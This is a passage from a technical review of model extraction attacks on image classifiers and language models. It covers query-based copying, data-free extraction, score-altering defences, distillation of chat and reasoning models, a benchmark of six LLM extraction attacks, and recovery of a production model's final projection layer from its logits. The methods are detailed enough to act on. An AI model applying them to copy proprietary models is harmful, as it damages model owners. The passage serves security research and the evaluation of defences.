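Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, repeated the attack with 100,000 ImageNet pictures and added two victims, one for German traffic signs and one for CIFAR-10. They then attacked two smaller networks that had never seen ImageNet:

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, ResNet-34 | 74.6% | 72.2% |
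| Birds, ResNet-34 | 77.2% | 70.9% |
| Retina scans, ResNet-34 | 71.1% | 53.5% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-34 | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 94.6% | 88.2% |
| Traffic signs, 5 layers, no ImageNet training | 91.5% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, no ImageNet training | 84.5% | 61.4% |

The object and bird results match the original ones well, but the retina result is weaker. The last two rows show a serious limitation, because the copies lost far more accuracy even though the attacker's method hadn't changed and these victims were smaller and less accurate. Switching the copy to a VGG-16 gained only two or three points. These victims differed from the earlier ones in depth and training method as well as starting point, so we can't be sure which difference was responsible. But the original experiments used only victims that started from ImageNet, which turned out to be a favourable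 choice.

Withholding the scores also did more damage than Orekondy and colleagues had found. The next table comes from a separate set of runs, with different baselines from those above:

| Victim | Classes | Copy from scores | Copy from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 256 | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Birds | 200 | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.1% | 53.6% |
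| Retina scans | 5 | 59.3% | 54.7% |

Atli and colleagues explain the pattern by the number of classes, since a label leaves out more when there are 200 alternatives. This fits the first two rows but doesn't explain why the copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier, with ten classes, lost 17.5 points while the traffic-sign copy, with 43, lost less than one. Atli and colleagues also expected commercial services to be harder to copy because many return only the top 10 or 20 labels out of thousands. Orekondy and colleagues' result with the top five scores suggests this would be a small obstacle.

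A poor choice of pictures can ruin the attack. When Atli and colleagues used retina scans to query the other classifiers, the copies' accuracy ranged from 3.9% to 41.9%. Even a good collection leaves predictable gaps. The CIFAR-10 victim rarely answered "horse" or "deer" when shown ImageNet pictures, so the copy had few examples of those answers. It recognised 79% of horses and 84% of deer, compared with the victim's 96% and 95%. For cars, the copy recognised 95% and the victim 97%. An attacker can predict these gaps by counting how often each answer appears in the transfer set, and can then look for more pictures that produce the rare ones.

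Unrelated queries are also easy to spot. Atli and colleagues trained a filter to distinguish the victim's normal inputs from ImageNet pictures. For the bird classifier, it caught 93% of the attack queries and let through 93% of the genuine ones. For the retina scan and traffic sign classifiers, both figures were 99%. The filter was almost useless for the object classifier, whose normal inputs look like ImageNet pictures. An attacker who sends pictures of the right kind would get past any such filter, and would probably get a better copy too.

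### Fewer queries, or no pictures at all

Semi-supervised learning helps an attacker who has plenty of suitable pictures but can make only a few queries. The attacker queries the victim on a small number of pictures and trains the copy on those answers and the remaining unlabelled pictures. The unlabelled pictures are useful because a shifted or slightly cropped picture of a 7 is still a 7, so the copy should give both versions the same answer, whatever that answer is. Jagielski and colleagues used this approach to copy a classifier of house-number photographs (the SVHN dataset, with ten digits). With 250 queries, about 25 per digit, the copy reached 95.82% accuracy and 96.38% fidelity.

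The copy was wrong on 4.18% of test images but disagreed with the victim on only 3.62%, so the two gave the same wrong answer on at least 0.56% of the images. The rest of their agreement could come from both models being right.

Semi-supervised training also reduces the number of queries needed to copy large models. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on a billion proprietary images, using part of ImageNet as their unlabelled images. They report that their attacks needed a sixteenth as many queries as earlier ones. However, they consider training on answers a poor way to achieve very high fidelity, partly because even copies trained on identical answers differ from one run to the next.

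An attacker with no pictures can generate them. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Maini and colleagues (2021) trained a second network, a generator, to produce images on which the copy and the victim disagree, then trained the copy to reduce the disagreement. These two steps alternate until the generator can no longer produce images that cause much disagreement. To improve an image, the attacker needs to know how a small change would affect both models. The attacker can calculate this for the copy but has to estimate it for the victim, by sending slightly altered versions of the same image and comparing the scores.

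Truong and colleagues needed 20 million queries to make a copy that reached 92% of a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy, which is 400 queries for every picture in the victim's training set. At the $1 to $2 per thousand queries that Orekondy and colleagues give as the going rate for image services, that would cost $20,000 to $40,000. The invented images also look nothing like photographs, so the filter that Atli and colleagues built, or one like it, would easily detect them.

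### Does the victim supply anything but labels?

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* raises a more basic doubt about these results. An attacker who already has thousands of suitable pictures and a good pretrained network lacks only the labels, which could be bought elsewhere. Commercial labelling services would have charged $2,000 to $2,400 for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, a small fraction of the cost of 20 million queries at image-service prices.

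The main experiment gave the attacker a random share of the victim's training pictures and compared three ways of labelling them: the victim's full scores, the victim's labels and the true labels. All three produced copies that were about equally accurate and learned at about the same speed, which suggests that querying the victim revealed nothing special about its decision function. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, the copy of a 95.54% accurate victim reached 79.21%, and with half of them it reached 92.09%. The pattern was similar for the object, bird and indoor-scene classifiers from *Knockoff Nets*.

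Seeing the victim's full scores, rather than only its labels, helped attackers who had little suitable data. In one test, the attacker had 1% of the training pictures and filled the rest of the query budget with random noise. The copy trained on labels alone reached 26.43% accuracy, and the copy trained on full scores reached 47.24%. With 10% of the pictures, the advantage shrank to about one percentage point.

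*Beyond Labeling Oracles* also explains why an attack can work with unrelated pictures, which have no true label for the victim to supply. Imagine a classifier with two input features whose boundary is a straight line. Two points on the line are enough to draw it, even if both are far from any realistic input. But if the boundary is straight only near the realistic inputs and bends several times elsewhere, queries outside that region reveal only the bends. On this view, unrelated pictures work because ordinary classifiers happen to behave similarly on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and an owner could change that.

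To test the idea, the researchers built a victim that returned its actual prediction when its confidence was high and otherwise gave a plausible wrong answer, the same one for similar inputs. Unrelated queries then lost most of their value, and at strict settings some attackers built worse copies than if they had sent only their few suitable pictures. Honest users also got more wrong answers. At one of the stricter settings, the victim misclassified 15.9% of genuine test images as unfamiliar, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 84.1%. The researchers present it as an experiment, not a defence.

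The objection applies to the SVHN copy, since the attacker had the right kind of pictures and the task is easy. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* reports that 5% of the SVHN training data is enough to train a good classifier. The objection also applies to the adaptive attack, which had a clear advantage only when the pool included the victims' training pictures. The bird result is less surprising than the 1% overlap in classes suggests, because ImageNet has many bird pictures, though few of the same species, and the adaptive attacker quickly focused on categories such as goldfinch, house finch and indigo bunting.

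Atli and colleagues found no overlap between the 43 kinds of traffic sign and ImageNet's categories, yet the copy recognised 94.8% of signs. A photograph of a piano, for example, has no correct label among the 43 signs, so the attacker could not have bought the transfer set's labels from a labelling service. The copy must have learned which sign is which entirely from the victim. The pretrained network doesn't explain the high accuracy, because the attacker used the same one against the five-layer sign classifier and got 54.5%.

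Most plausibly, unrelated pictures work when the victim responds to them in an orderly way. A victim that began with ImageNet training still has detectors for the things in ImageNet pictures, whereas a small network trained only on signs may respond more or less arbitrarily to a picture of a piano. This would support the explanation in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* of why unrelated queries work, but not its stronger claim that the victim is just a source of labels. That claim holds for attackers with enough data of the right kind.

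The distinction matters for fidelity because a copy that gets most of its skill from the attacker's own data and pretraining should be right where the data is clear, but has no particular reason to repeat the victim's mistakes. The CIFAR-10 copy by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, for example, outperformed its victim but repeated only a small share of the victim's errors. The objection is about cost for a thief who wants a working classifier, while for an attacker doing reconnaissance, it means that a highly accurate copy may be a poor guide to the victim's weaknesses.

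### Altering the scores

An owner who doesn't want to withhold the scores can falsify them. Several older defences apply a fixed distortion to every answer, but an attacker can learn to undo it. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) calculates a different distortion for each query, chosen to harm a copy as much as possible without changing the label.

The owner first trains a small network as a stand-in for the attacker's copy and works out which small change to its weights would make it disagree more with the victim. The owner then saves two versions of the stand-in, one moved a step $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction and one moved the same distance in the opposite direction. For each query $x$ and class $k$, the difference between them is

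$$\Delta_k=\frac{\log p^{+}_k(x)-\log p^{-}_k(x)}{2\varepsilon},$$

where $p^{+}$ comes from the worse version and $p^{-}$ from the better one. If $\Delta_k$ is positive, a copy that learns to give class $k$ a higher score on this picture should become worse in general. The service therefore multiplies each true score $p_k$ by $e^{\lambda\Delta_k}$ and rescales the scores to sum to one. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength.

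A fixed strength causes trouble when the victim is unsure. Take a picture of a dog, with invented values for $\Delta$:

| Class | True score | $\Delta$ | Served at $\lambda=0.5$ | Served at $\lambda=0.474$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.70 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Cat | 0.20 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Ship | 0.10 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

At $\lambda=0.5$, the label changes to "ship" and an honest customer gets a wrong answer. With a fixed strength of 0.5, this happened to 26.1% of the labels in a test on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The defence lowered the victim's accuracy by 12.2 points and the copy's by only 5.9. Ullah and Khojasteh's solution is to calculate, for each picture, the greatest strength that leaves the top class slightly ahead:

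$$\lambda(x)=\min_{k}\frac{\log p_{\text{top}}-\log p_k-0.05}{\Delta_k-\Delta_{\text{top}}}.$$

The minimum covers only classes whose scores are approaching the top class's score, and the result can't be negative or exceed the strength the owner requested. In the example, "ship" sets the limit, at $(1.946-0.05)/4=0.474$. The customer still gets "dog", but a copy trained on these answers learns to give "ship" a high probability for images of dogs.

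The attacker in their experiments sent every picture in the victim's training set, without labels, and trained a small network on the scores. These are the accuracies at the highest strength tested under this limit, $\lambda=3$:

| Dataset | Victim | Copy, true scores | Copy, altered scores | Copy, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 71.23% | 47.34% | 29.95% | 47.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.70% | 81.44% | 51.80% | 81.55% |
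| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 80.07% | 47.84% | 34.51% | not reported |

The defence does not change the victim's accuracy. The paper also reports that agreement between the copy and the victim fell from 0.49 to 0.31 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.83 to 0.52 on CIFAR-10, about as much as the copy's accuracy did. The altered scores therefore made the copy a worse classifier overall, as well as less faithful to the victim.

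The last column shows the weakness of the defence. Because the labels are all genuine, an attacker who ignores the scores and trains on the labels gets exactly the same transfer set as before. In these tests, that attacker was no worse off, since the true scores had been no more useful than labels. On a typical picture, the CIFAR-10 victim gave all the classes except the top one a combined probability of less than a millionth. The result matches that of *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, where the attacker also had the right pictures.

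Altered scores might do more against an attacker who depends on them. The accuracy of Atli and colleagues' copy of a bird classifier fell from 54.8% to 18.0% when they trained it on labels instead of scores. If a defense made the scores unreliable, an attacker sending unrelated photographs to a classifier with hundreds of classes would have to choose between those scores and labels alone. Ullah and Khojasteh didn't test this case. Their attack was also fairly weak without any defense. Its CIFAR-10 copy, made with the victim's own training pictures, was less accurate than the one Atli and colleagues made with unrelated ImageNet pictures, though the two studies used different networks for both victim and copy.

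Altering the victim's scores to hinder copying can make the copy better. Raising the temperature flattens the scores without changing the label. On CIFAR-100, serving scores at a temperature of 4 improved the copy by 4.7 points, because it made the victim's scores for the other 99 classes large enough to learn from.

The defence also harms customers who use the scores, for example to decide when to ask a human, even though the labels stay correct. In the example above, the score for "dog" fell from 70% to 41%.

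To hurt an attacker who uses only labels, the owner has to give out some wrong labels. Ullah and Khojasteh removed the limit for a random tenth of pictures, always the same ones, so that repeating a query reveals nothing new. On CIFAR-100, the copy trained on labels dropped from 47.0% to 38.5%, and the victim's accuracy dropped by 6.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the copy lost about 8.5 points and the victim 7.9, so the defense hurt the owner's customers almost as much as the attacker.

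## Language models trained on another model's text

An attacker can copy a language model much like an image classifier, by training another model on its answers. But it is harder to tell whether the copy agrees with the original when the answers are text instead of labels.

Even a perfect copy of a language model would often disagree with the original, unless the service always returned the most likely token. A language model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token and usually drawing one at random, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. If a model has a 90% chance of repeating itself at each step, it will reproduce a 100-token reply word for word only about once in 38,000 tries. Correctness also varies between runs. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), one model's scores on the same 30 competition problems (AIME 2024) range from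 60% to 80%.

Many attacks that search for inputs close to a decision boundary don't work on text, because text can't be varied smoothly. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) tried an equivalent for text in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, with limited success.

### Comparing two replies

Researchers mostly use three measures. A task score is simply task accuracy under another name.

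Text similarity compares the two models' replies to the same prompt. The simplest version counts shared words. Suppose the victim answers "late 10th century" and the copy answers "10th century". All of the copy's words are in the victim's answer (a precision of 1), and two of the victim's three words are in the copy's (a recall of 2/3). The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=0.8.$$

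BERTScore, a more flexible version, uses a language model to measure how similar the words are in context, so "doctor" gets credit for matching "physician". Researchers often rescale it so that identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score about 0. Both versions give higher scores to texts that share a format and vocabulary, even when they differ in important ways. "Take 5 mg daily" and "take 50 mg daily" score as nearly the same despite the different doses, while a one-word answer and a paragraph can score as very different even if they are equally correct.

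Agreement on multiple-choice questions is the measure closest to fidelity as defined for classifiers. It is the share of questions on which both models pick the same option. It does not measure how the models write and, like fidelity, it includes questions that both models get right.

### Copying BERT with nonsense

Krishna and colleagues copied models built from BERT, a language model that Google had released publicly. Developers fine-tune BERT, meaning that they train it further for one task, such as labelling a review as positive or negative or picking out the words in a passage that answer a question. It doesn't write replies. The copies also started from the public BERT, but the attacker had no real examples of the task.

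Some queries were random words, and others were sentences or paragraphs from Wikipedia. To make a question about a passage, the attacker picked words from it at random, put a word like "what" in front and added a question mark. One result was "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?" The next table gives each copy's score on the real task, followed by its agreement with the victim on the same test inputs. The figures are F1 for the passage questions and percentages for the other tasks.

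| Task | Queries | Cost | Victim's score | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 / 92.8 | 91.4 / 94.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 / 80.4 | 77.8 / 82.2 |
| Questions about a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 / 78.1 | 86.1 / 86.6 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | training failed | 66.8 / 72.5 |

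The last result is weak, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. With 50 times as many queries, at a cost of $516, the copy reached 72.7% accuracy and 84.7% agreement. Withholding the confidence scores did little to protect the victim models. Copies trained on labels alone lost at most 0.8 points of accuracy, perhaps because these tasks have only two or three labels.

Agreement was much lower on new nonsense questions about passages, at 59.2 F1 for the copy trained on Wikipedia text and 50.5 for the one trained on random words. These questions have no right answer, so models can't agree simply by being right. Krishna and colleagues also trained five victims on the same data, changing only the random starting point. These agreed with one another at 90.4 F1 on real test questions, 53.0 on nonsense questions made from Wikipedia text and 41.2 on those made from random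 words. The better copy therefore matched its victim less closely than a retrained victim would have on real questions, but both copies matched it somewhat more closely than a retrained victim would have on nonsense, which suggests they had learned a little of what was peculiar to that victim.

One defence is to let the victim model reply that a question has no answer. A victim trained this way rejected 97.2% of the random-word questions, and the copy's overall score fell to 48.8 F1, compared with the victim's 80.4. But an attacker can discard most of the rejections before training the copy.

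### ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many developers fine-tuned small public models on its replies, and some reported that their models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that users had posted online.

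About 70 crowd workers compared replies to 255 prompts without knowing which model wrote each reply. They rated around 70% of the best copy's replies as good as ChatGPT's or better. The researchers left out programming prompts because the workers couldn't reliably check the answers.

On tests with known answers, training on the conversations did not improve the copies' scores and sometimes lowered them. A 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20% to 15% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, on which ChatGPT scored 31%. The copies did not improve on programming or general-knowledge tests either, even when trained on more conversations. Targeted training worked much better. The same model reached 27% on Natural Questions when the researchers trained it on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of that test.

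The crowd workers had been responding to style. Gudibande and colleagues measured it by comparing each reply with one from ChatGPT, and used a second ChatGPT reply to the same prompt as a rough upper limit:

| Similarity to a ChatGPT reply | Before training | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
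| Word overlap | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 |

By these measures, the copy's answers were almost as similar to ChatGPT's as ChatGPT's own answers were to each other, but the copy had far less knowledge. The copies also became less toxic because they had learned to decline the kinds of requests that ChatGPT declined. Training data can also pass on less visible traits. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better starting model would help developers more than additional imitation data.

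### Distilling written reasoning

That conclusion no longer holds for mathematics and programming. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and a student trained on this working learns from every step as well as the result. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model and several smaller models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on its output. The smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 were trained on about 800,000 examples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). A student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the AIME 2024 problems. DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and needs no teacher. That model solved 47.0%. DeepSeek owned the teacher, so this wasn't an attack, but the students learned from text that an outsider could also have collected.

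Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on 1.2 million examples of written reasoning:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 8.0% | 53.3% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025) | 16.3% | 51.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 24.6% | 53.7% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice) | 12.7% | 10.2% |

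The examples covered mathematics, programming and science, so most of the improvement is still on the kinds of task in the training data. But the improvement is now larger than in 2023, and it extends to new problems, such as those in AIME 2025, which Guha and colleagues didn't use while developing their method. The model did no better on Humanity's Last Exam, where many questions require specialised knowledge.

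*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) suggests that training on another model's text can give a student new abilities, rather than only bringing out those it already had. When models were given many attempts at each problem, one distilled from R1 solved problems that its starting model could not. Reinforcement learning mostly made the starting model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

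None of this shows that the student reasons like its teacher. Guha and colleagues trained better students on text from QwQ-32B than on text from R1, although QwQ-32B scored lower on the target tests. Filtering out wrong answers did not significantly improve the students. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that the best teacher depends on the student. According to *Beyond Imitation* (2026), even a correct solution may not help a particular student. The paper tests a solution's usefulness by showing the student part of it and checking whether the student can finish it.

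Commercial services now usually hide a model's reasoning and show a short summary, partly to prevent copying, and several companies have reported copying on a large scale. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured how much a student model loses when the reasoning is hidden. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 of R1's answers and tested it on JEEBench, a set of problems from India's engineering entrance exam. Its score fell from 28.3% to 21.6% when it trained on final answers alone, but rose to 43.7% when the full reasoning was included. R1 itself scored 87.1%. Hiding the reasoning is only a partial defence, because student models also improved when they trained on substitute reasoning that another model had written to fit the visible answers. The substitute doesn't have to match the victim's actual reasoning, so a student can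 gain skill this way without becoming a faithful copy.

### Six attacks with 1,000 queries each

Studies of these attacks are hard to compare because they use different models, queries and budgets. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (October 2026) tested six attacks under the same conditions. The victim was Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and every copy started as Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attacker saw only the victim's text replies and had 1,000 queries. Four attacks drew their queries from a shared pool, 80% of which came from real conversations with chatbots and the rest from collections of test-style questions. The fifth, Model Leeching, put such queries into its own templates. The sixth, QEDKS, started with three questions and generated the other 997 from templates and the victim's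 earlier replies.

Accuracy is the average over six tests, including MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The benchmark measures fidelity with rescaled BERTScore on 3,000 other prompts. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences that repeat an earlier one in the same reply.

| Attack | What the copy learns from | Accuracy | MMLU | GSM8K | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
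| SeqKD | The victim's full replies | 61.10% | 58.64% | 84.84% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | Only the answers, cut out of the replies | 61.05% | 63.35% | 77.48% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| LoRD | The victim's replies and its own attempts | 57.41% | 46.40% | 84.46% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| SODA | Preferring the victim's replies to those of the SeqKD copy | 61.12% | 58.47% | 85.06% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| GAD | A second network that tries to tell its replies from the victim's | 55.80% | 35.10% | 86.05% | 0.148 | 0.563 |
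| QEDKS | Full replies to its generated questions | 59.10% | 58.52% | 84.08% | 0.349 | 0.119 |

QEDKS had the highest fidelity but only the fourth-highest accuracy. Its fidelity was just 0.011 higher than SODA's, which could easily be chance. Model Leeching is a much clearer example of how accuracy and fidelity can differ, with almost the highest accuracy and by far the lowest fidelity.

Accuracy and fidelity can diverge this far because fidelity depends entirely on what the copy writes, while most of the accuracy tests don't require it to write anything. Five of the six are multiple-choice, and the benchmark scores them by checking which option the copy assigns the highest probability. Model Leeching trains on bare answers, so its copy presumably gives short replies where the victim gives explanations, but it can still pick the right option. Model Leeching came last on GSM8K, the only accuracy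 test that requires a written solution. QEDKS keeps the victim's complete replies, so its copy still writes like a chatbot.

More queries didn't reliably produce better copies:

| Attack | Accuracy, 100 queries | Accuracy, 10,000 queries | Fidelity, 100 queries | Fidelity, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70% | 60.54% | 0.343 | 0.139 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 56.30% | 0.337 | −0.009 |
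| SODA | 60.86% | 61.44% | 0.344 | 0.159 |
| QEDKS | 59.88% | 57.69% | 0.350 | 0.350 |

With the published settings, SeqKD changes the copy's weights once every 32 examples, so 100 queries allow only three or four small changes. The resulting copy must be almost identical to the starting model, yet its fidelity and accuracy are about the same as after 1,000 queries. Liu, Zhao and colleagues don't report scores for the starting model, but it would probably have scored near the top of the table. QEDKS may have the highest fidelity simply because it changed how a Llama model already writes less than the other methods did.

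Copies trained with SeqKD and SODA became much less faithful with 10,000 queries, and more than 40% of the four-word sequences in their replies were repeats. This looks more like a fault in the training than a limit on what a copy can learn from the victim's replies.

### Defences in the same benchmark

The defence tests used a different pair of models. The victim was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the copies started from Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained as a chatbot. Without a defence, the SeqKD copy's fidelity was −0.019, so its replies were no more like the victim's than unrelated text. The same attack with the same budget had scored 0.337 when the copy started as a chat model. This suggests that most of the earlier fidelity came from the starting model, although the model families also differed.

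Three defences, ADS, DOGe and Trace Rewriting, alter the victim's replies to make them less useful for training. Each cell gives the copy's accuracy and fidelity:

| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% / −0.02 | 56.8% / −0.04 | 56.6% / −0.04 | 57.3% / −0.02 |
| SODA | 57.7% / 0.04 | 58.3% / 0.04 | 57.5% / 0.04 | 57.1% / 0.04 |
| QEDKS | 63.3% / 0.14 | 59.8% / −0.07 | 63.8% / 0.18 | 62.6% / 0.09 |

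ADS was the only defence that had much effect, and only against QEDKS. DOGe made the QEDKS copy slightly better. The SeqKD and SODA copies had learned so little from the unaltered replies that a defence could prevent hardly anything.

Other defences hide a statistical pattern in the replies, which a copy may inherit and be identified by. None of the three that the benchmark tested worked consistently. One of them, Radioactivity, produced a p-value of about $2.6\times10^{-8}$ for the QEDKS copy, but it produced almost the same value for a QEDKS copy trained on unmarked replies, so the low value was not reliable evidence of copying.

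How often detectors flagged suspicious queries depended on where the queries came from. Two of the three detectors, MMD and SEAT, flagged every batch of QEDKS's generated questions but at most one in 20 of SeqKD's batches, which were mostly real users' prompts. The third, PRADA, flagged one of the four ordinary batches and almost none of the attacks.

In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) propose a defense that wastes the attacker's queries. When a session looks suspicious, the service mentions an obscure topic, such as an obsolete medical theory, in its replies. An automated attacker that bases new questions on earlier replies will then ask about that topic. With GPT-4.1 as the victim, this lowered the copies' agreement with it on benchmark questions by 6.2% on average. The defense has less effect on attackers who choose their questions in advance.

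### What the copy already knew

Almost every copy in these experiments started from a capable pretrained model, so a high score may mostly reflect what that model could already do. The simplest control is to test the starting model as well. Dai and Dong build this into their definition of the attacker's advantage,

$$\text{Adv}=\text{Utility}\big(f^{(B)}\big)-\text{Utility}\big(f^{(0)}\big),$$

where $f^{(0)}$ is the starting model and $f^{(B)}$ is the copy after $B$ queries. It can change the picture completely. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the student that learned from R1's full reasoning scored 72.2% on MATH500, a test of competition mathematics. That is 79% of R1's own score of 91.6%, which sounds like a successful copy. But the student had scored 71.2% before the training, so it gained one percentage point.

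A student model may also improve because it gets extra practice on the task, whichever model supplies the answers. Researchers can test for this by changing the teacher. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained models with under a billion parameters to summarise articles. Learning from a reasoning model raised the quality score by 18.7 points over the untrained model, while learning from a non-reasoning model of the same size raised it by 0.6, which is within the margin of error. The improvement therefore came from something specific to the reasoning model's text.

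A stricter test replaces the victim's answers with the true ones, as *Beyond Labeling Oracles* did for images. Krishna and colleagues did this with QANet, a small network without BERT's pretraining. Trained on the real passages and questions, QANet reached 79.6 F1 with the true answers and 79.5 with the victim's, so here too the victim added nothing. The nonsense attack relied heavily on pretraining. With questions made from Wikipedia text, QANet reached only 58.9 F1, while the copy that started from BERT reached 86.1.

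These controls concern skill. To test fidelity, researchers need to know how often the victim agrees with models that nobody trained on its answers. The October 2026 benchmark includes such a comparison as part of DuFFin, a method for identifying copies. It counts how often each model picks the same option as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 508 difficult multiple-choice questions:

| Model | Copy of the victim? | Agreement with the victim |
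|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (starting model) | No | 27.8% |
| SeqKD copy | Yes | 25.2% |
| SODA copy | Yes | 25.4% |
| QEDKS copy | Yes | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | No | 36.0% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | No | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 70.5% |

The SeqKD and SODA copies agreed with the victim slightly less often than their starting model did, while the QEDKS copy moved clearly closer to the victim. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had trained as a chatbot, probably on much of the same data as the victim, agreed with the victim most often, so an owner using this test to search for copies would have accused the wrong model.

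## Recovering the last layer of commercial language models

A copy trained on a language model's text has its own weights, which reveal nothing reliable about the original's. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered some of the actual weights of models that OpenAI was selling, at a cost of a few dollars per model. Their attack starts from the output, whereas the attacks on ReLU networks start from the input, and it recovers only the last layer. It involves no training and does not need to account for how the rest of the model works, so it can handle models far too large for the earlier methods.

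### Why the outputs reveal the hidden dimension

A language model turns a prompt $p$ into an internal state $g(p)$, a list of $h$ numbers, where $h$ is the hidden dimension. The projection layer then multiplies this list by a matrix $W$ to get one logit for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$z=W\,g(p).$$

The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden dimension. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192. In the smallest, 32,000 logits depend on only 4,096 numbers, so most combinations of logits cannot occur.

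A toy model has four tokens and a hidden dimension of two. One prompt gives the logits (1, 2, 3, −1) and another gives (3, 1, 4, 2). Because the hidden dimension is two and neither vector is a multiple of the other, every logit vector this model can produce is $a$ times the first plus $b$ times the second. An attacker who has these two vectors sends a third prompt and sees only that its first two logits are 4 and 3. Then $a+3b=4$ and $2a+b=3$, which gives $a=b=1$. The full vector is therefore the sum of the other two, (4, 3, 7, 1), so the attacker can work out the last two logits without seeing them. In this model, the third logit is always the sum of the first two, and the fourth is the first minus the second.

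An attacker who doesn't know the hidden dimension can keep collecting logit vectors until new ones are always combinations of the old ones. Real logits contain rounding errors, so the combinations are never exact. The attacker instead calculates the collection's singular values, which measure how far the vectors spread in each of a series of perpendicular directions. For the three toy vectors, they are 10.7, 2.4 and 0, though rounding errors would make the last one tiny instead of zero. To estimate the hidden dimension, Carlini and colleagues find the largest ratio between one singular value and the next, and count the values before that drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, no drop appears until the attacker has more than 2,048 vectors.

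The same calculation, a singular value decomposition, also gives the matrix $W$, but only up to multiplication by an unknown $h\times h$ matrix. In the toy model, $W$ could be either of these:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\\3&4\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the first two prompts, $W_1$ with internal states (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives the same logits as $W_2$ with internal states (1, 2) and (3, 1). The attacker sees only these logits, so can't tell which combination of matrix and internal states is on the server.

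An attacker can recover $W$ more precisely for most language models, because they rescale the internal state to a standard length just before the projection layer. All the internal states then lie on a sphere, and the logits lie on a stretched sphere, or ellipsoid. By fitting that ellipsoid, an attacker can determine $W$ up to a rotation or reflection. Carlini and colleagues proved that nobody can do better from the outputs alone, since rotating every internal state and adjusting the weights to match leaves all the logits unchanged. For a hidden dimension of 2,048, fitting the ellipsoid halves the number of unknowns, from about 4.2 million to 2.1 million. Carlini and colleagues tested the method only on a model with 14 million parameters, because the calculation quickly becomes too large. According to *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026), the best known way to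 find the ellipsoid through a typical API takes on the order of $h^3$ queries, or about a billion for a hidden dimension of 1,024.

Rounding might eventually help the attacker. Providers often round each weight to 4 or 8 bits, and probably only one version of the matrix is made up entirely of the values this allows. Finding that version is NP-hard in general, and Carlini and colleagues left it as an open problem.

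### Getting all the logits from five log-probabilities

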